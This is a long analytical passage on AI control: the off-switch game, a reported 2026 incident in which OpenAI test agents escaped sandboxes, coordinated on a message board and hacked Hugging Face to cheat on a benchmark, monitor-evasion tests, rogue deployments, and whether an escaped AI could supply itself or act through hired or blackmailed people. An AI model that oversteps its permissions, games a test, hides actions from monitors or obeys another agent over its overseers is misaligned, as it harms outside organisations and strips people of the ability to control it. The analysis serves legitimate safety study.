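Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a design that would give a robot a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It moves first, and it can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

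Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out a pile of old papers. Throwing them out is worth 10 to their owner if they are rubbish and −10 if they are treasured letters. The robot estimates a 60% chance that they are rubbish.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits and the owner always chooses correctly, the owner will allow the clearing when it is worth 10 and stop it otherwise. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

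Waiting is the robot's best option, so it has no reason to disable its switch. If the owner switches it off, it learns that the plan was bad, and it loses nothing because its only goal is the owner's good.

The result changes if the robot grows more confident or the owner less reliable. The last column assumes that the owner makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, in either direction.

| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Wait for an owner who is always right | Wait for an owner who is wrong 5% of the time |
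|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

Waiting is never worse if the owner is perfect. With the fallible owner, the robot accepts the switch when it is 60% or 90% confident, but gains by bypassing it at 99%. When the possible gains and losses are equal, as they are here, the robot should wait if it thinks the owner is less likely than itself to be mistaken.

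Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the person is rational and the robot thinks the plan might be either good or bad, the robot has a strict incentive to allow shutdown. If the robot is certain what the person wants, waiting for the person's decision is optimal only when the person never errs. They also accept that some refusals are reasonable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

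The chess robot doesn't get this benefit. Its goal is to win games, not to serve its owner's interests, so the owner's decision to unplug it provides no more useful information about that goal than a random power cut would. The household robot's safety depends on both its aim of serving the owner's interests and its uncertainty about what they are.

The result therefore depends on several assumptions. As a robot learns more about its owner, it becomes more confident and has less reason to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and describes the original paper's assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. The game also starts with a robot that already cares about the right thing. Developers would have to train a model to care about it and then confirm that they had succeeded.

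An agent also has to know whose permission counts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused in July after recognising that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent had waited for approval, as the robot in the game does, but it accepted approval from an agent that had no right to give it, and carried on.

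OpenAI has since expanded training that resembles the game's lesson. Its automatic graders now reward models for asking for clarification, recognising a broken task or stopping safely. This may make waiting a habit, but the habit could fail on tasks unlike those in training.

### The cost of waiting

In the off-switch game, the robot loses no points by waiting. At 90% confidence, waiting for a perfect owner to decide gains it one point over acting at once, so if the delay lost it more than one point, it would do better not to ask. Companies face the same choice on a larger scale. An agent that checks with a person before every doubtful step gets less done than one that doesn't, and a company that pauses for safety may lose customers to one that keeps going.

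Anthropic had made the best-known pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced its safety policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that month.

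Vinge's old objection to bans, that they only let someone else get there first, is a serious argument for such a condition. The other developer may also be less careful. But the condition removes the promise in a close race, when the temptation to skimp on safety is greatest. A company far ahead can pause without losing its lead, and is the least likely to need a promise to make it do so.

The commercial argument for controls has to weigh two possible losses. Releasing a system that nobody can govern is bad for business, but so is holding back a system that probably would have been fine. Under competition, even companies that aren't reckless can release systems without adequate controls, if each judges that its own risk is small and that waiting is certain to lose it months.

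Marcus concedes much of this in his remark about greed. If people can switch the systems off but won't, they have not strictly lost control. But the systems will keep running, and they may be harder to switch off by the time people change their minds.

### What failed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions away from the outside world. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

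About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), and no person told them to do so. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside investigators from METR and the research group Redwood Research, examined the agents' conduct for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

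OpenAI's account makes it possible to say what became of each control:

| Control | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards that customers' versions have, such as safety classifiers and automatic review of actions | Absent from this test |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | In use elsewhere at OpenAI, but not running here |
| Sandbox | Present and tested beforehand; the agents overcame it |
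| Staff response to early warnings | Failed to stop the tests |
| Ordinary security monitoring | Raised an alarm on 27 June and again on 19 July |

Staff had several chances to stop the runs earlier. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. After the June alert, on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the people who handled that incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. The company began stopping the runs only after the July alarm, and it does not mention any resistance from the agents.

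The agents were capable, but they were also stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board during the incident came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer by cheating, but they kept attacking because they had read that the test also checked whether a solution used the intended route. OpenAI's version did not check this, so days of intrusion gained them nothing.

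Anthropic disclosed a different failure at the end of July. Its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so the case shows how easily a careful company can set up a barrier wrongly, but gives little evidence about whether Claude could defeat one that worked. Axios adds that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

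The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, which tended to have more than one each, and about 92% of runs had none. The count measures how often agents overstepped, not how often they escaped. It would be evidence against controls only if the relevant controls had been running. Even a low rate would produce many incidents at a company that runs thousands of agents.

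### Bad security practice or a warning?

Marcus sees the Hugging Face attack as a drill, not a sign that machines are uncontrollable. A person at OpenAI launched it, and either a physical firewall or the company's ordinary classifiers would have prevented it. He thinks it makes no sense to call a system uncontrollable after giving it such a head start. Riemer and Peter interpret the attack in much the same way and blame OpenAI's security governance.

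OpenAI's findings support much of this. When OpenAI re-created the conditions with the prompt and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in another test, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

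Both results need some discounting. A hundredfold fall is large, but if a tenth of 1,200 agents would otherwise have attacked, about one still would, and one agent that shares its discoveries may be enough. The replay tested the monitors on a known case, after OpenAI had used its investigation to make them better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

The sandbox doesn't fit Marcus's account so well, because OpenAI had tested and validated it, and the agents got out through software flaws nobody had known about. His physical firewall would have been a stronger barrier, and OpenAI has since moved in that direction. Munkittrick is confident that a program on a closed network would stay there, but this depends on the network really being closed, and before July OpenAI mistakenly believed it had isolated these models.

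The sceptics' arguments are also in tension. Pinker expects AI to be safe because competent engineers test it and fit safeguards. Riemer and Peter attribute the break-in to the developer failing badly at this. If they are right, the machines were controllable, as Marcus claims, but a leading developer didn't control them, which counts against Pinker's forecast.

The accident happened during a safety test. Companies run such tests to learn what a model can do before they release it, and they may switch safeguards off to see its full ability. Testing an agent that can act on other computers is already a kind of use, because the agent can affect those computers during the test.

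OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the outside investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it may be the last warning shot people get. That is a personal judgement, and the agents' motives give some reason to doubt it. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and left.

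Still, hardly any of the damage depended on malice. The agents had the ordinary task of passing a test, but they had too few limits and caused the kind of harm that sceptics expect only from a machine that wants power. The incident was a failure of security practice and also evidence that such failures now matter far more, because software used to stay where it was installed even when administrators were careless.

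### Pauses, a shelved model and outside inspectors

Developers reacted to these incidents much as Pinker would predict. OpenAI paused one kind of training for models it intended to release, moved staff to security and safety, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. In September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. The monitoring was on this time, and Business Today reports that it flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

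The September case is better evidence for controls than the replay, because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. One layer of controls was misconfigured, but another caught the result. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

Later that month, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done.

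This is the clearest evidence for the sceptics. A company in fierce competition gave up a planned release of its flagship model because the model didn't reliably follow instructions, and no law or disaster forced it to. The evidence is limited because the delay was short and because withholding a model from customers does nothing about the risk inside the company, where the July agents had been running.

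Outside inspection has grown too. For a report covering February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to see whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a very small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

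That finding supports Marcus, because it means companies could still switch their agents off. But METR limited the finding to the period it had studied, and expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The July break-in came after that period.

METR also tested Anthropic's monitors by having one of its researchers work inside the company for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the researcher's notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately if Anthropic had been monitoring them too. Today's models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors can check it. If a future model could plan without writing out its reasoning, much of the case for relying on monitoring would be lost.

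Inspectors depend heavily on the companies' goodwill. Wijk and colleagues had six days in total on OpenAI's premises, although they report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum post of the findings, objects that OpenAI set very restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wants inspectors to have the same access as American crash investigators, by law if necessary. METR labels nearly all the reviews on its list as partnerships with the developer; the exceptions are three reviews of Chinese models.

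A proper inquiry would also take longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to trace misbehaviour to the training that produced it and to judge whether the developer's remedy will work. METR says this could take weeks or months.

### Since October 2026

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, after cutting them off from the internet. It first had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is an example of Pinker's safety culture working. But the defences still had flaws after a summer of repairs, and finding several can't show that none remain.

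By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. The Hugging Face break-in was the most serious case it has described publicly.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that events in July showed why the company should not rely on sandboxes alone for highly capable models. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings, including all internal use that involves tools. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, from training to release.

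Some of this copies industries that Pinker holds up as models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI paused. Ideally these would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

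Developers are also still competing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping the previous version and, as Bloomberg notes, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI cut corners, since two months may have been enough to fix the faults, but outsiders have little way to tell.

The off switch has improved. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to stop itself. But someone still has to give the order, and to do that they need to see what the agents are doing. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected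 the safeguards on its products, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

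## Could machines build their own supply chain?

An AI system that had escaped every control would still need electricity, and its chips would eventually wear out. It would depend on people for as long as they made the replacements. To become materially independent, it would need machines that could refine metal, wind motors and print chips as well as assemble robots, and it would also need machines that could build all of this equipment.

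### Von Neumann's constructor

Some people argue that machines can't reproduce even in principle. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, collects the usual reasons. One is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. No number of cars, for example, could build the assembly line that made them. Another is that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on for ever.

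The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in the late 1940s. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with an arm and a tape of instructions:

1. The machine reads from the tape which part it needs and picks one up at random.
2. If the part is the wrong one, the machine throws it back and tries again.
3. It joins the parts together as the tape directs, until it has built a second body like its own.
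4. It copies the tape onto a blank tape in the new body and switches the new machine on.

The tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, because the machine uses it in two ways. The machine follows the tape's instructions when it builds, but copies the marks on the tape without interpreting them. Cells use DNA in much the same way, though von Neumann worked out the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

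Von Neumann also proved rigorously that a pattern on an endless grid of squares can build copies of itself, so self-reproduction is logically possible. But his physical machine is supplied with ready-made parts, and according to *RepRap*, by Jones, Haufe and colleagues, he left out fuel and energy altogether. A real machine would have to obtain its own parts, fuel and energy.

### Closure

Closure is the share of a machine system's own parts, materials and energy that the system can produce for itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the lunar factory design in the NASA study, divide the problem into three:

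- *Matter closure:* the system can make every material and part it contains, and put the parts together.
- *Energy closure:* it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so.
- *Information closure:* it can direct all the work itself.

A system with full closure still takes in ore and sunlight, but it gathers them without help. A system can have one kind of closure without the others. For example, a factory on the Moon could make all its own parts and still lack information closure if operators on Earth steered it.

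Matter closure is hard because the machine that makes a part has parts of its own. Suppose a design begins with 1,000 kinds of part, and the equipment for making each kind adds an average of 0.5 new kinds. Those 500 new kinds add another 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. If the average is 0.9, the total is 10,000. If it is one or more, the list never ends and the system can't close.

Freitas and Zachary think the list does end, because Earth's industry already makes all the machines it uses. They also say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

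Partial closure is much easier, but it limits growth. If a system makes 96% of its own mass, every 100 tonnes of new machinery needs 4 tonnes from outside. In general,

most it can build in a year = yearly imports / (1 − closure)

With imports of 100 tonnes a year, this gives:

| Closure by mass | Most it can build in a year | Without imports |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 tonnes | Nothing |
| 96% | 2,500 tonnes | Nothing |
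| 99% | 10,000 tonnes | Nothing |
| 99.9% | 100,000 tonnes | Nothing |

Suppose the 96% system starts at 100 tonnes and can double every year. In its first five years it needs 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tonnes of imports, all below the limit of 100 tonnes a year. In the sixth year it would need 128 tonnes. From then on it can add only 2,500 tonnes a year, so its growth becomes linear. If imports stop, building stops once the stock of imported parts runs out, however small a share of the system those parts make up.

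The 96% is close to a figure from a real design study, hosted by the National Space Society, for a factory in space that would turn lunar material into solar power satellites. The factory would produce roughly 100,000 tons a year, of which about 4,400 tons would come from Earth. But copying the factory itself might need a larger share of imports.

### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Robots would melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for a floor, then dig up more soil and carry it to a chemical plant. Other machines would turn the extracted elements into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary allow one year to set up the seed, which would then produce 100 tons of its own components each year. They calculate that if every finished machine helped to build the next ones, the factory would be producing about a million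 tons a year after ten years.

That calculation assumes full closure. Earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves put closure at 90 to 96%. Engineers call the remaining parts "vitamin parts" because the system needs them in small amounts and can't easily make them. Freitas and Zachary's examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

They also worked out how much soil the factory would have to process. For each element,

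soil per kilogram of product = element's share of the product / (its share of the soil × the fraction recovered)

As an invented example, suppose the product is 1% copper, the soil is 0.001% copper and the plant recovers 93% of the copper in the soil. Each kilogram of product then needs about 1,075 kilograms of soil. The plant can extract the other elements from the same soil, so the total needed is the amount for whichever element requires the most soil.

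| What the factory is made of | Elements | Soil per kilogram, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of materials that US industry used in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simpler mix, from US consumption in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

All three pass 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The last few per cent take at least ten times as much soil, so Freitas and Zachary think it may be cheaper to import them from Earth. These figures cover only chemical elements. A factory with plenty of pure silicon is still a long way from making a computer chip, and Freitas and Zachary call their numbers for the factory's components "only crude estimates".

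*Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a later paper, proposes starting with a system that can't fully copy itself and raising its closure step by step. People would operate the machines remotely at first, and the machines would later become autonomous. In the paper's simple model, this takes as little as 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years. The approach avoids the import limit only if local industry eventually makes everything, including the electronics.

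### RepRap

RepRap, the best-known machine that makes part of itself, is much smaller. It is a desktop 3D printer, developed mainly at the University of Bath, that builds objects from layers of melted plastic. One RepRap printed parts that were assembled into a second, and in May 2008 the second made its first part, a belt tensioner.

Jones and colleagues report that RepRap, a 3D printer, makes 48% of its own parts, but this excludes nuts, bolts and washers. Including them lowers the share to 13%. Both figures count parts rather than weight, so a plastic bracket counts as much as a motor, which RepRap can't make. People supply the power and plastic, buy the steel rods and electronics, and assemble the machine.

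Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, expected a redesign to raise the share to 67% and three new printing heads to raise it to 94%. At 94%, the machine would still not make its motors, heating element, cable and some of its electronics. The RepRap project later gave a figure of 70% on its website and said future versions would print their own circuitry, though not their chips. The missing parts are much the same as NASA's vitamins.

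RepRap's inventor, Adrian Bowyer, intended the printer to depend on people. He modelled it on flowers, which depend on bees and give them nectar in return. People assemble the printer and get useful objects from it. About 2,500 machines existed within a year and a half. RepRap spread because people helped it, so a replicator can succeed even if it depends entirely on people.

### From quartz to a working chip

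For AI, the hardest imported part to replace is the chip. Suppose a 100-tonne factory contains 100 kilograms of chips and can make everything else. It can make 99.9% of its own parts by mass, but none of its copies will work without imported chips.

Chipmaking starts with quartz. A furnace uses carbon to strip out the oxygen, which leaves silicon that is about 98% pure. Chips need silicon with less than about one foreign atom in a billion, so a chemical plant turns it into a volatile compound, distils the compound and recovers the silicon. Another plant melts the purified silicon in a crucible made of exceptionally pure quartz and slowly pulls out a single crystal. Saws cut the crystal into thin discs called wafers, which other machines polish.

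A chip factory, or fab, then builds the circuits layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the wafer or add material where the pattern allows. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines, and it shipped 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

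According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the light comes from a plasma made by hitting tiny droplets of tin with laser pulses 60,000 times a second. Glass lenses would absorb the light, so the machine steers it with mirrors that each have more than 100 layers.

ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report for 2025, and about 80% of its bill of materials comes from outside the company. Many parts have only one source. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany is the sole supplier of the lenses and mirrors, and ASML says it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss stopped producing them for long.

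Machines then cut the finished wafer into chips and test them. For AI chips, the machines usually mount each processor next to stacks of memory, on a base with very fine wiring. That assembly sits on a board whose insulating film comes mostly from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company.

These figures describe today's industry, which isn't necessarily the smallest one that could work. ASML's 5,100 suppliers presumably include some that aren't needed to build lithography machines, such as firms that sell it office furniture. But lithography machines contain chips, so a system would need a supply of chips before it could make its own.

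### Skill, repairs and time

A complete set of drawings wouldn't be enough to copy this industry. People who run complicated equipment know things they have never written down, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. Under Intel's long-standing "Copy Exactly!" policy, a new fab reproduces an existing one in great detail because engineers can't always tell which details affect the result. ASML says engineers with the expertise it needs are scarce, it usually can't hire them from other industries, and they take longer to train as its machines become more complex.

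Machines would have one advantage here. Once one robot had learned a skill, its maker could copy the software to every other robot of the same type. But the first robot would still have to learn the skill, probably by making mistakes on expensive equipment.

The need to replace worn-out machinery also limits growth. Suppose the 96% system's machinery lasts 20 years, so a twentieth of it wears out each year. If the system builds 2,500 tonnes of new machinery a year, it stops growing at 50,000 tonnes, because everything it builds then replaces something worn out. At that size, it would shrink if it stopped receiving imports.

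New capacity is also slow to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It had postponed the opening because it couldn't find enough skilled workers, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. ASML says permits, hiring and its suppliers' capacity are among the things that slow its expansion. Robots might remove the need for hiring, but concrete would still take as long to set.

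Sceptics illustrate this with another version of the Roman thought experiment. They argue that the ten cleverest scientists alive, if sent back to ancient Rome, could not make an iPhone. The scientists would need a chip factory, a power supply, mines and refineries, people to run them all, farms to feed those people and a government to keep order. They might manage it eventually, but even an optimistic estimate would be about a century.

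The century is a poor guide to how long an AI would take, because an AI, unlike the scientists, would start with modern industry around it. Even if machines did need a century, that would only delay their material independence.

### Biology, inheritance and simpler designs

The usual reply to doubts about full closure is that life already has it. A plant uses air, water, minerals and sunlight to build all its parts, including the equipment that copies its genetic instructions. But Jones and colleagues point out that nearly every species depends on others to survive and breed, and that only a few microbes can live on minerals alone. The living world as a whole is closed, as an economy might be, but most species are not. No organism makes steel or microchips, either. Biology proves that some self-reproducing systems are possible, but not that robots and data centres could form one.

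The more practical reply is that machines could use the existing supply chain instead of building a second one. The existing chain already has matter and energy closure, but it relies on human work, which machines would have to take over. Hay's worry that a computer can't act on its own hardware then becomes a question about how many industrial jobs robots can do.

Inheriting existing factories would make the task much easier, but the last few jobs machines couldn't do would still matter as much as the last few parts they couldn't make. If robots did 99% of the work in a chip factory but only people could repair the lithography machine, production would stop soon after the people left.

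Machines could also use simpler materials and parts. In the lunar design, cutting the number of elements from 84 to 18 reduced the soil needed by a factor of about 66. Chips can be simpler too, and ASML says that older lithography machines can make the simplest kinds. A robot arm would work with such chips, but an advanced AI model would need vastly more of them, and much more electricity, to do the same computing. Simplification therefore helps ordinary factory machinery become self-sufficient more than it helps the AI that is supposed to run it.

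### Molecular manufacturing

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a way to avoid nearly the whole supply chain. He imagined "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond. Assemblers could build almost anything that chemistry allows, including more assemblers. If each one took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, a single assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Anissimov's robots made from carbon in the air would need something like these assemblers.

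Molecular manufacturing would solve the closure problem by replacing thousands of specialised suppliers with one general method and a few simple chemicals.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that controlling a reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, and that the many "fingers" needed could not fit into so small a space. The fingers would also be too sticky, because the atoms they moved would bond to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) already bring molecules together in the right positions without gripping every atom. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and asked how a water-based system could make materials like steel or silicon crystals.

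Everyone's body contains trillions of working molecular machines, so Drexler's reply answers the claim that no such machine could work. But cells make a limited range of materials, and Smalley's question about the rest is still fair. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions molecular manufacturing systems could perform, how fast, or with how many errors. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler.

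Drexler himself came to think that self-replicating assemblers were unnecessary. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that it would be needlessly complicated to build a machine that finds its own raw materials, carries its own instructions and copies itself. They preferred a desktop factory with its machinery fixed in place. It could make the parts for another factory, so production could still double repeatedly, but people would have to supply purified chemicals, power and designs.

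Production can therefore grow exponentially without any machine that reproduces by itself. Drexler's later design deliberately gives up closure, because a factory that depends on outside inputs can't replicate out of control. To become independent, an AI would have to supply those inputs itself, although supplying a few chemicals looks far easier than replacing ASML.

### Robots in factories

Engineers have been predicting factories without workers for half a century. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese government study from the 1970s that planned a plant with ten workers instead of about 750 and listed "self-reproduction" among its goals. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a factory in which robots would make other robots. It expected to employ 100 people there in the first year and, after five years, to produce about four times as much with 200 people, less than a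 tenth of the usual workforce.

Fanuc's plan shows that a process can be highly automated but far from self-sufficient. The robots making robots still needed supervisors, and the factory had to get its steel and electronics from outside.

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, including about 542,000 installed that year. Most do jobs like welding, moving parts or assembling a product in a place laid out for them. They are fast and accurate as long as everything arrives in the right place. Clearing up after a breakdown or tracing a leak is much harder for them, because each case is a little different.

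Humanoid robots are supposed to fill that gap, since they could use tools and workplaces designed for people. The start-up Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about 11 months. This was real production work, though the figures come from the company and the robots did a single repetitive task. Figure also said that the forearm failed most often. A robot workforce would have to repair its own forearms and make the replacement parts.

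The top of the chip supply chain still depends heavily on people. ASML ended 2025 with more than 44,000 employees, and it lists finding and keeping enough staff among the obstacles to making more machines.

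## Does an intelligence explosion need machines that reproduce?

An AI system can help design its successor without making the successor's chips, because people make them and AI companies buy as many as they can get. Whether a singularity needs self-reproducing machines therefore depends on how far AI can go on hardware that people supply. The answer differs for runaway progress, loss of control and material independence.

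### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress:

| Loop | What AI improves | What the loop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | Chips that already exist |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and the way fabs make them | Existing fabs, perhaps with some new equipment |
| Chip production | The number of chips | More fabs, and more power and materials to supply them |

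New software can run immediately on existing chips. A new chip design has to be manufactured in a fab, which takes months. New fabs take years to build, and only the third loop needs them.

Even that loop doesn't need factories that build themselves, because people can build and staff them, so runaway progress doesn't require Munkittrick's economy of "solely robot labor". According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of AI chips produced already doubles roughly every year. On that trend, a world that could run 270 million AI systems one year could run about 540 million the next. If a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office employee, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would give investors a strong reason to pay for more factories.

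The software loop could also produce large gains before anyone needed a new factory. Davidson's thousandfold gain in a year, if it happened, would equal ten yearly doublings of chip production. 80,000 Hours expects this stage to take months, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. A shortage of chips for experiments might stop the loop far sooner, but nobody has measured how soon.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects a limit for a different reason. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, late 2023), he argues that most valuable work depends more on knowledge than on computing power. A gifted physics student might reach the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks, but another 180 would mostly repeat the first 20 and would not make her superhuman. Lee expected AI to level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason.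 Going further requires trying things in the world, as Thomas Edison did when he tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb.

AI has since begun to prove things in mathematics that no person had proved, so it can go beyond human knowledge where software can check the answer. Lee's argument holds up better for filaments, which have to be tested physically. But the software loop could still produce runaway progress, carrying AI far beyond people in programming and AI research, even if advances in battery chemistry depended on someone building and testing the batteries.

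### Acting through people

An AI that had escaped its developers' control couldn't do physical work itself, but it might be able to pay people to do it. A commenter on another of Lee's Understanding AI articles points out that people already earn money in remote jobs and can use it to hire workers in cities they will never visit. An AI could do the same, or it could blackmail someone. Another commenter thinks the AI wouldn't need accomplices, because Amazon warehouse workers pack whatever orders appear in the software and couldn't tell if those orders came from an intruder.

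Lee replies to an essay by Holden Karnofsky in which AI systems develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He grants the AI a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and asks what it would do next. A large factory would need a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. A remote island would have no port or airport, and deliveries to it would attract attention. Small workshops around the world could make small arms, but Lee doubts they could make the heavy weapons a global war requires.

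This argument is strong when a project needs many helpers. Suppose, for illustration, that each helper has a 0.5% chance of realising what the work is for and reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 5% with ten helpers and over 99% with a thousand. A robot army needs many thousands of people, so Lee is probably right that somebody would notice.

However, an AI can escape control without an army. It may only need a few people to rent computers, sign contracts and pay the electricity bill, and none of that looks suspicious. Even if someone reports it, others have to believe the report and act. A company that earns a lot of money from the system may not act on an employee's warning.

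Sceptics argue more convincingly that people can stop maintaining and supplying AI systems. Every data centre depends on technicians, power companies and chipmakers, so a society could shut its AI systems down without having to defeat them. This restraint is strong while the systems are easy to do without, but it weakens as people come to rely on them. If a hospital schedules its operations, orders its drugs and pays its staff through one AI system, turning it off would harm patients first.

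Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how people might permanently lose their influence this way without any sudden disaster, by handing over one decision after another until they have no realistic way to take them back. They add that delegation alone doesn't have this result, since people may keep the power to overrule or replace the systems. For example, a hospital that still rehearses working on paper has kept that option.

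Lee accepts much of this. He finds it "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it then turned against them. He would rather keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure than try to prevent the creation of a hostile AI. This advice is sensible, but companies have a commercial reason to ignore it, and it makes safety depend on controls after all. Lee has shown that an AI without robots would struggle to conquer the world by force, but people could still gradually lose control of it while being well paid to do all its physical work.

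### Copying software

Anissimov feared both self-copying programs and self-building robots, which would reproduce in very different ways. A computer can copy a program by writing its data to another existing machine, but making another computer requires a chip fabrication plant.

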